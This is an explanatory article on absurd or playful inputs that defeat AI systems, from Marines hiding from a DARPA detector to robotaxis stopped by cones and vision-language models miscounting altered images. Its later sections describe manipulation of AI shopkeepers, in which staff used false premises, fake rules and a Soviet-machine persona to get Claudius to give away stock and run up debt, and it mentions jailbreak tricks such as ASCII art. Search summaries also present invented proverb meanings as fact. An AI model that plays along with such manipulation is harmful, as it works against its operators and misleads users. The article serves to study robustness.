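# Absurd and playful inputs that defeat trained AI systems

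## What an absurd input is, and why eight Marines went unseen

An absurd input is something a person deliberately does or says to a trained AI system that an onlooker would find silly and would not expect to work on another person. Such inputs have defeated systems that recognise objects in camera images, programs that play games, and chatbots that run shops. Some of these systems had done well in their makers' own tests. The subject is part of the study of robustness, or how well a system keeps working on inputs unlike its training data.

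In one widely retold example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot to warn infantry squads of approaching people. A squad of US Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle and eight Marines played a game in which anyone who touched it undetected would win. The robot detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind the branches, mostly hidden except for a smile.

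### Where the story comes from

The account is second-hand. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, told it to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. Scharre published it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book on AI and military power. It spread through news stories shortly before the book came out, including Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot*. No data from the test are public.

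DARPA confirmed the story only loosely. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a spokesperson said that the passage "appears" to concern an early prototype test in a programme called Squad X Core Technologies, but that nobody at DARPA had read the book. The spokesperson added that the team's detector exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a much harder environment, but DARPA gave no figures for that experiment either.

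It also gave no date, but other records narrow the range. According to DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015), the agency picked nine organisations to start developing the technology in December 2015. Root moved to a different DARPA office in June 2019, according to a speaker's biography, DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) shows that a successor programme was already running field tests with Marines in California by late 2018, and an "early prototype" more likely predates those tests. So the game probably took place between 2016 and 2019, most likely early in that span. The software was already old when the story became famous, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

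The anecdote is more credible because Root was describing a failure of his own programme, which gave him little motive to exaggerate. But the passage that PC Gamer reproduces describes the tricks of only five of the eight Marines, and the retellings differ on small points. Business Insider credits the Marines with inventing the game, whereas Root, as quoted in Task & Purpose, speaks as the person who wanted to see it played. The sample is also small. Even if the eight approaches are treated as independent trials (and two of the Marines shared a box), eight misses are statistically compatible with a detector that would catch such approaches three times in ten.

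More seriously, there is no control, because nobody has reported how often the robot detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day. Scharre's explanation is that the robot had learned to detect people walking, and that somersaults, boxes and trees lay outside what it had learned. This is plausible, and most later commentary assumes it, but a prototype that detected hardly anyone would have produced the same score. The explanation also depends on which sensors the robot used, since a rolling body is as warm as a walking one and a cardboard box hides both warmth and shape. In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Root told Stone about a Squad X ground system that combined infrared scans, motion data and still images, but nothing links that system to the prototype in the traffic circle.

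The Marines were red teaming, which is security engineers' term for attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its faults. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, a Marine adviser to the successor programme, said in DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) that such experiments let Marines see "what it can do and, more specifically, what it can't do".

### What counts as absurd

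Researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs designed to make a model fail. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition that covers any input an attacker supplies with the intention of causing a mistake. Every absurd input is an adversarial example under that definition, but the best-known adversarial examples are not absurd or funny. They are photographs in which a program has altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but an image classifier gives the altered copy a different label.

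Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. The next may change it visibly if the content survives, so that a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person. A freer attacker may make up any input that would look genuine to a human, and a still freer one may use any input that carries a required content. The last has no constraints, and someone typing nonsense to a chatbot is often in this position. The Marines had one constraint, which was that a human body had to reach the robot.

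Absurd inputs therefore belong to the less restricted end of the scale, where the attacker does not have to look innocent. Two giggling men in a box would alarm a human sentry, so the trick works only where the machine is the sole observer or the people nearby do not mind. Much of the research literature leaves such cases out, and even the term "unrestricted adversarial example" often excludes them. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial images, calls earlier descriptions imprecise and offers a formal definition that requires the change to be imperceptible.

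Ordinary lies are harder to separate from absurd inputs, particularly with chatbots. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, distinguishes among "jailbreaks", tricks that get a chatbot to disobey its makers' instructions. Some resemble the confidence tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is only a joke. Others are "things no human would ever fall for", such as a dangerous question spelled out in ASCII art (pictures made of typed symbols), which a model answered. By this distinction, a forged letter from the head office is an ordinary lie because a tired clerk might believe it, while telling the clerk that he is a vending machine is an absurd input because no clerk would.

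The definition excludes accidents because nobody chooses them. If a hiker trips and rolls down a slope past the robot, and the robot fails to detect a person, it makes the same error as it did with the somersaulting Marines, and the error may have the same cause. But such accidents are very rare, and the hiker won't repeat the fall to avoid detection.

The definition has no sharp boundary because onlookers differ, and the fir tree is a doubtful case. Soldiers have always used foliage to hide from other soldiers, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive human eyes as well. Scharre thought that a human would easily have seen through all the Marines' tricks. That is hard to dispute for the somersaults, but whether a human would notice a man behind a fir tree depends on the distance, the light and whether his face is visible.

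### Average error and worst-case error

The training distribution is the range of situations a system's training examples came from, and how often each occurred. For the robot in the traffic circle, it was six days of Marines walking. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything common in that range. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test cases that developers use to compare systems. Coverage is the share of the situations a system will meet that are represented in its training or tests. An adversary is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail.

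The usual way to score a trained system is by its average error:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a situation, $y$ is the right answer to it, and $f(x)$ is the system's answer. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the system is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over situations drawn from the distribution $D$. Developers estimate this average loss on examples held back from training, which normally come from the same source as the training examples.

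Worst-case error allows an adversary to interfere before the system answers:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The set $A(x)$ contains everything the adversary could turn the situation into without changing the right answer. If $x$ is a Marine walking towards the robot, $A(x)$ includes the same Marine somersaulting, crawling or wearing a box, and the right answer is always "person". The adversary picks the $x'$ in $A(x)$ that does the most damage, a formulation that also appears in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025). If the adversary can change nothing, $A(x)$ contains only $x$ and the second formula reduces to the first. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes the same relationship for its own version of the two quantities.

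A detector's average error can be far lower than its worst-case error. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of people who walk and everyone who somersaults, and one approach in a million is a somersault. Its average error is about 1.0001 per cent, to which the somersaults contribute almost nothing, and a benchmark of ten thousand ordinary approaches would most likely contain none of them. But if anyone who approaches is free to somersault, the worst-case error is 100 per cent. The average error predicts how often the detector will miss people who aren't trying to evade it. This is why Gilmer and colleagues warn that measuring error on held-out data from the training distribution may not reveal such failures.

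Adversaries also change the average by changing how often situations occur. Once people know a trick works, they use it more, so a situation that was one in a million when the developers collected their data can become common. Coverage then falls even though the system hasn't changed.

In theory, the most damaging input is hard to find, because the adversary in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* needs to know both the trained model and the true relation it approximates. The Marines had no access to the robot's software, but if they were the squad that had walked in front of it all week, they had a good idea of what it had and had not been shown. Trying a somersault was a form of "simple guess-and-check", which *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists among the known ways of defeating image classifiers, along with pixel changes found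 by optimisation and ordinary rotations of the image.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to measure something close to worst-case error directly. Defenders would submit a program that labels images as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the program, could submit any image, provided that a panel of human judges agreed unanimously on which of the two it showed. The panel was needed because an attacker's image might have no correct label in advance. One confident mistake would break a defence, and the main prize would go to the first defence to survive 90 days. A program could abstain on every hostile image without penalty, but it had to label at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that it could not simply abstain on everything.

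### Four ways of failing

Abstaining carries no penalty in that contest, but on a road it can itself be a failure, so "error" is too coarse a word for the cases that follow. A system may miss what is there, as DARPA's robot missed the Marines. It may misread what it detects, as when a driverless car treats a stop sign printed on a T-shirt as a real one. It may halt as a precaution, as robotaxis did when pranksters put traffic cones on their bonnets; the cars are designed to stop when the situation is unclear, and the pranksters exploited that. Or it may play along by acting on a false or silly premise that it could have recognised as false, as a newsroom's vending-machine chatbot did when staff told it that it was a Soviet machine.

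The distinction matters because these failures need different fixes. More training pictures of somersaulting people might fix a detector that misses them, but they wouldn't help with a car that stops because its makers decided it should stop when in doubt. A chatbot that plays along may already have learned enough to refuse.

There are four competing views of these failures. The first is that absurd inputs succeed because developers trained their systems on data too narrow to include them. The second, which fits chatbots best, is that training rewards an assistant for going along with whatever story its user tells. People who study game-playing programs tend to stress the opponent instead, arguing that any fixed system will eventually lose to someone who keeps searching for its weaknesses, whether or not the winning move looks silly. Sceptics reply that the famous cases prove less than they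 seem to, because they are few, often old and poorly documented, and people remember them for being funny.

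## The view that the training data left these inputs out

On this view, the robot in the traffic circle had learned exactly what its developers gave it to learn. Training adjusts a detector only until it separates the examples in its data. If every person in the data walks, a detector can score perfectly by relying only on an upright outline and a striding gait. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer on the training data without being what the task is about. Walking is not what makes something a person, but the robot's data came from six days of Marines walking and included no people who moved in any other way.

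In its strongest form, the view holds that silliness is a side effect of rarity. People hardly ever approach by somersaulting, which makes a somersault both funny to watch and unlikely to appear in a dataset. An injured soldier dragging himself along the ground would not be funny, but the sight would be just as rare and just as likely to go undetected. The view also makes testable predictions. Errors should cluster in conditions that the training data lack, accuracy should recover when those conditions return to normal, and adding the missing examples should fix the errors they cover.

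### An invented detector

The following detector is invented, and far simpler than any real one. It measures three features of whatever approaches, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how tall and upright the outline is ($u$), how strongly the lower part moves like striding legs ($g$), and how much the whole shape rotates ($r$). It adds them up with these weights:

$$s = 3u + 2g + 0r$$

The detector reports a person if $s$ is at least 4. Its developers trained it on walking people and on ordinary objects such as lamp posts. A lamp post is upright but does not stride, so the detector needs both features to pass the threshold. Nothing in the data rotated, so training never moved the weight on $r$ from its starting value of zero.

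Suppose the developers now add somersaulting people to the data and retrain. For simplicity, assume that only the weight on $r$ changes, from 0 to 4.

| What approaches | $u$ | $g$ | $r$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lamp post | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Person somersaulting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Person creeping under a box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
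| Tumbleweed | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

The somersault now passes the threshold. The box still scores 0.9, because a creeping box is not tall and does not stride or roll. Detecting it would take another feature, such as feet under the cardboard. The repair has also made the detector report a tumbleweed as a person. The developers could add tumbleweeds to the data too, but they would then have to anticipate the next input that causes an error.

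### Objects in odd poses

Real image classifiers have shown the same pattern. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that a car might encounter, such as a school bus, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier correctly identified 83 per cent of the renders from common angles, better than its score on real photographs. When a program rotated and moved the objects at random, median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to about 3 per cent.

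That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because random placement puts some objects too close to the camera or too far away for anyone to name. Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed" task. Their other measurements are harder to dismiss. When the classifier got a pose right, tilting the object by about 8 degrees could typically produce an error. The classifier also did far better on ball-like objects, as the view predicts, because a ball looks much the same from every side and so has no unusual pose.

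Alcorn and colleagues also tried the repair by adding the troublesome poses to the training data of an older classifier, AlexNet. Its median error on random poses of the 30 objects dropped from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects of the same kinds, kept out of training, it dropped only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent. The network had learned what those particular objects look like in unusual poses, which helped little with other objects. The invented detector's trouble with the box is a milder case because the box was a new trick, whereas AlexNet failed on the same trick with a different object.

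Ordinary photographs give a similar result. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the room, camera angle and rotation of the object chosen at random. The 50,000 pictures include chairs lying on their backs and other arrangements that people would not normally photograph. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet's own pictures of the same kinds of object. Seven people who tried the task got about 95 per cent right.

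Barbu and colleagues had a record of the room, angle and rotation for every picture, so they could trace where the drop in accuracy came from. The accuracy gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the conditions that suited the classifiers, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had relied on how people usually photograph things.

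Retraining on the new pictures helped less than a simple reading of the view would suggest. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of one classifier on some of them. Its accuracy rose from 29 to 39 per cent with 8 examples of each object, and to only 50 per cent with 64. Retraining only the last layer leaves most of the network unchanged, so a fuller retraining might have done better. Still, on other datasets, 8 examples per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points.

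### A printed sign, tyres and a pencilled moustache

Cases from outside the laboratory lack such controls, so the view has to be inferred from what happened. In 2024 Jason Carr, who lives in Arizona, stood at the edge of a road wearing a T-shirt printed with a realistic stop sign. Jordan Mulach reported for the motoring site CarExpert that a Waymo robotaxi stopped, and drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the car had simply stopped for a pedestrian. Carr then stood on footpaths, and the robotaxis stopped in three of four further tests.

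Hiding the shirt is the better answer to the objection, because it removes the sign and leaves the man. Mulach doesn't report how often the cars stopped for a plain shirt on the same footpaths, and four tests are few. But it is easy to see why a detector might learn this shortcut. In ordinary driving footage, nearly every red octagon marked "STOP" is a sign that a car must obey, so a detector can do well in training without learning what the sign is attached to. Developers couldn't just tell a car to ignore signs on people, since road workers and crossing guards hold up stop signs that drivers have to obey. The training data would need to contain both these signs and ones printed on clothing. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard that had caused no harm.

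Russia's tyre-covered aircraft are a better-known example with weaker evidence. In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage, and The Defense Post describes several bombers and fighters covered the same way. A year later, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered an explanation at a public discussion in Washington. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" the plane.

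The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as official confirmation of the tactic's purpose. The fuller quotation in Business Insider is more modest, with Moore introducing the planes as a "classic unclassified example" of how computer vision fails but citing no test and no missile that had missed. Other observers thought the tyres might be shields. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* called their effectiveness unknown and suggested they might also break up the aircraft's heat signature. Any failure may also have nothing to do with training data, because a missile that compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target need not contain a trained system.

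Todd Humphreys stated the same idea more clearly in June 2026, when Russian vehicles appeared in bold stripes as Ukraine stepped up attacks with AI-assisted drones. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Humphreys as saying that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". Humphreys also expected any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the drones' makers could retrain the classifier on thousands of striped vehicles. Both claims follow from the view that the training data left these inputs out. Humphreys gave a reason to expect the stripes to work but did not report how many drones missed.

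In July 2025, users in Britain found that they could pass a face scan for age verification by pointing a phone at a screen showing Sam Bridges, the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* reports that this worked on Discord and Reddit, which used checks from two different companies. Discord's check required users to open and close their mouths, and Reddit's required a facial movement. Players could make Sam do both in the game's photo mode.

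The age estimate was arguably correct, because Sam looks like a grown man. The test for a live person in front of the camera failed. Asking the user to move catches someone holding up a printed photograph, but a game character can also move on command. It is not known whether either company had trained its check on computer-generated faces, so the data may have been at fault, or the designers may have relied on movement as proof that a live person was present.

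The story of a child fooling an online age check with a drawn moustache spread more widely than its evidence justifies. Euronews (2026) reported on a survey by Internet Matters, a British child-safety organisation, of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. A third of the children said they had got past an online age check in the previous two months, but that figure covers every method, including false birthdays and borrowed identity documents. The moustache story comes from one mother, who caught her 12-year-old son drawing one on with an eyebrow pencil, after which the check estimated his age as 15.

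A system that had learned to associate facial hair with age would make this mistake, and the association would be a good one in a dataset of undoctored faces. But nobody reported the same check's estimate for the boy's bare face. Estimating age from a face is difficult, so the check might have been wrong by three years even without the pencil.

### Cars that stop on purpose

Missing training examples poorly explain the traffic cone incidents of 2023, although these seem similar to the T-shirt case. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that opposed the spread of robotaxis in San Francisco, found that placing a cone on the bonnet of an empty car would immobilise it. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, the car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times. *Angry San Franciscans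 are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the group's published instructions, which were to find a cone, check that the car was empty and place the cone gently. Cruise, one of the two companies affected, said that the pranks had little effect on its fleet.

Neither company explained to reporters why a cone stopped the cars. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied how harmless objects make self-driving software behave oddly, told KQED that overly conservative programming is part of the reason. Developers fear a collision much more than a needless stop. Wan worked with open-source data, not these companies' cars, so this is an informed guess about them, though a good one. A car may detect the cone correctly and still stop as a precaution, as a human driver would before getting out to remove it.

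In 2026 people trapped robotaxis by standing in front of them. The detectors worked, since a car has to detect a person to be trapped this way. Training on thousands more pictures of people standing in roads would make the cars stop more reliably. The designers could change the outcome by letting the cars reverse, edge forward or call for help, but these are decisions about what risks to take near people, and the designers can't make them by adding data.

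### Pictures that contradict the usual facts

The robot in the traffic circle had learned from a week of footage, but vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, learn from a large part of the internet, so they should be a hard test for this view. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the unaltered originals correctly. On the altered versions, they answered 17.05 per cent of the counting questions correctly, averaged over seven kinds of picture, and about 2 per cent when the picture showed an animal with an extra leg.

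About three-quarters of all their answers were the correct number for the normal object. This is a shortcut, because in real photographs recognising a bird and recalling that birds have two legs gives the same answer as counting the legs, and recalling is easier.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, repeated the exercise with 554 pairs of pictures, newer models and a better comparison with people. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, although they saw each picture for only a few seconds. The human scores overstate how accurate individuals are, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, but they rule out the possibility that the altered pictures were unclear. On the altered pictures, 77 per cent of the models'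 errors were the usual count. The models gave the usual count more often when something had been removed (about two-thirds of pictures) than when something had been added (roughly a quarter to a third).

Alzahrani and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores. Switching it on for four open-weight models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images had been digitally altered raised the average for all sixteen by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture of the parrot, rather than the word, prompted the usual answer.

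How badly models fail depends a good deal on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 15.1 per cent on counting in edited pictures and 85.1 per cent on questions about edited industrial scenes. Newer models also do better on some of the older material. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 35.7 per cent on Vo and colleagues' altered game boards, while GPT-4.1 scored zero. But most of the models tested in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images* (2026) still performed close to chance when a picture reversed an object's normal function or state.

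These results only partly fit the view. Three-legged birds were surely rare in the training data, which explains how the habit formed. But Vo and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the models' image-processing stage with 95 per cent accuracy. The models therefore had the information they needed to count the legs, although their later stages made little use of it.

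Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They gave models worked examples before each question, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5" and a normal parrot labelled "2", without retraining them. With sixteen examples, the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had just taught it how to format its answers, both scores should have risen by similar amounts.

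Vo and colleagues had reported that worked examples did not help, and that some models' replies included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two teams used different models and examples. Wang and colleagues balanced the possible answers and mixed normal pictures with altered ones, which may have made it clearer that the task was to look at the picture. Their method helped small models much less, and it lowered the largest model's score by 6.3 points when counting the legs of normal animals.

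*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a related failure in a robot arm controlled by a model called π0.5. The arm faced three drink cans of the same shape, and the model had been trained mostly to fetch one of them. When asked for either of the others, it often went wrong, although the movement required was identical. The model could make the movement and tell the scene apart from others, but its training had given it little reason to use the name of the can in the request.

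### Whether broad training can replace a list of silly acts

An obvious objection to this view is that developers can never collect all the missing examples, because people can always think of another silly act. The view's defenders reply that developers don't need every example. A system trained on enough varied material, or on simulated scenes that vary everything at once, may learn what a person or a bus is in general and cope with poses it has never encountered.

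The best evidence for this view comes from Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rotated 3D models of everyday objects and asked people and AI systems to choose between two names for each. People got 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model not built for this test, got 97.7 per cent, so it already practically matched people on at least this kind of odd input.

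Broad training data alone does not seem to explain Gemini's result. SWAG, another network in the comparison, was trained on 3.6 billion images but scored 70.1 per cent on a test where guessing would give 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model like Gemini, scored 62.5. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, which makes the test somewhat unfair to networks, but SWAG reached only 82 per cent on the rest. The experiment can't separate the effect of Gemini's data from that of its design.

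Simulation has a more mixed record. Alcorn and colleagues showed that rendered objects can be realistic enough to train on, but training AlexNet on 30 of them barely helped it recognize seven others. They thought many more objects might help, but expected more from models that represent three dimensions directly. Thirty objects is a very small collection, so a simulator with many thousands might still work.

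More ordinary training data may even make models worse at handling altered pictures. Vo and colleagues found signs of this in two model families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, where the larger models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. Adding the word "Adidas" to a picture of a four-striped shoe also lowered accuracy. The evidence on size is mixed, however, because larger models did better in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested. Models trained specifically to count did better in Vo and colleagues' test, at 36 per cent on average, which suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Another million photographs of birds would show almost only two-legged ones. The training data need pictures of animals with an unexpected number of legs, which people would have to create deliberately.

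## The view that assistants go along with whatever story they are told

The large language models behind chatbots learn from text that contains a great deal about the Soviet Union, vending machines and confidence tricks. The claim that it is a Soviet vending machine is therefore more familiar to a shop-keeping chatbot than a somersaulting Marine was to DARPA's robot. On this view, chatbots can often tell that such a premise is false but act on it anyway, because their training rewarded them for being helpful and for making sense of whatever a user typed.

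In training, a model first learns to continue text of every kind, including novels, plays and jokes, where a good continuation fits what came before, however strange. Developers then adjust the model using examples and ratings of its replies, and replies that do what the user asked tend to rate higher than replies that question the request. PC Gamer's *Security researchers have leveraged bad maths to get around AI safety guardrails* calls the result "sycophantic, 'yes, and' machines". "Yes, and" is a rule of improvised theatre that a performer accepts whatever a partner has just made up and adds to it.

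An invented calculation shows how sensible ratings could produce this habit. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for playing along with an odd request that is innocent, loses 10 for playing along with one meant to exploit it, and gets nothing for refusing. Suppose also that it can't tell the two kinds apart. If a share $p$ of odd requests is innocent, playing along earns on average

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot 10=11p-10$$

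This is positive when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If 99 of every 100 odd requests in training come from people who want a story or a joke, playing along earns 0.89 points per request on average. In a shop where half the odd requests are attempts to get free stock, the same habit loses an average of 4.5 points per request.

The calculation also shows that this view overlaps with the one about missing training data, since the mix of requests changed between training and the shop. But this assistant needs a way to tell an innocent request from a hostile one, or a reason to ask for evidence, and more facts about vending machines would not help with either.

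### Explaining proverbs that do not exist

In April 2025, people began searching Google for phrases they had made up, followed by the word "meaning". Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, often explained these phrases as established sayings. One summary described "You can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that you can't trick the same person a second time. Google told Brian Barrett of Wired that when a search is nonsensical or rests on a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant material in the little web content available, and that they sometimes show a summary to give helpful context.

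This interpretation is quite good. Most people would probably guess something similar if pressed, but they would add that they had never heard the phrase. The summary presented its guess as fact, without that caveat. This fits the view, because the user asked for an interpretation by including the word "meaning", and the system supplied one. Ignorance would explain the answer almost as well, since there are many obscure proverbs and a model may be unable to tell a rare one from an invented one.

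### Tungsten cubes at a loss

Shops test the view better because making money conflicts with giving customers whatever they ask for. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. The shopkeeper, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

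One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal. Others followed, and Claudius started a line of "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

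An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". Some of its other mistakes don't fit that explanation and look like failures of business sense. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An assistant that simply agreed to requests would have ordered the drinks. When another customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, it changed nothing.

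Employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, but it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. These refusals could fit the view if training had given Claude much more practice at refusing dangerous requests than at refusing discounts, but they do show that "whatever story they are told" is an exaggeration.

### A chief executive and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools that let it see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. It also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money. Claudius became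 much better at dealing with customers acting in good faith, but its "eagerness to please" still made it an easy target for customers acting in bad faith.

One engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Then another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The episode is less damning than it sounds, because few human shopkeepers have heard of the law either, and many would have made the same mistake.

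The naming of the chief executive is better evidence. Claudius held a vote on what to call its new chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague said, without offering proof, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for this name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in to give Seymour the job back.

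Seymour was supposed to stop Claudius from being so generous, and it did cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent and the number of giveaways by half. But it refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Some of those customers presumably deserved their refunds, but Anthropic does not say how many. Still, Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour, its chief executive.

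Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses. The view would predict this, since a supervisor with the same training should have the same habits. The two also encouraged each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had spent the night exchanging increasingly excited messages about "eternal transcendence".

A fixed procedure helped more than the manager did. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. But the company made many overlapping changes, and its employees had grown tired of pressing for bargains, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much the procedure contributed.

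### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, a new group of customers began using a Claudius machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The paper's Joanna Stern had agreed to host it, and the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted Stern's account. The machine was a cabinet with a touch screen and a fridge bolted to its side. It had no locks or sensors, so it relied on customers' honesty and a camera Stern had fixed to the top. Stern also stocked the shelves and recorded their contents.

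The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from Anthropic's first phase. While only a handful of people could message it, Claudius followed its rules strictly. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and Claudius became less strict as they haggled with it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine built in 1962 and located in the basement of Moscow State University. After hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius accepted the role and declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was supposed to last one day.

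Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was violating a company rule, which was fake, about revealing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, as well as bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though Stern's team returned the PlayStation.

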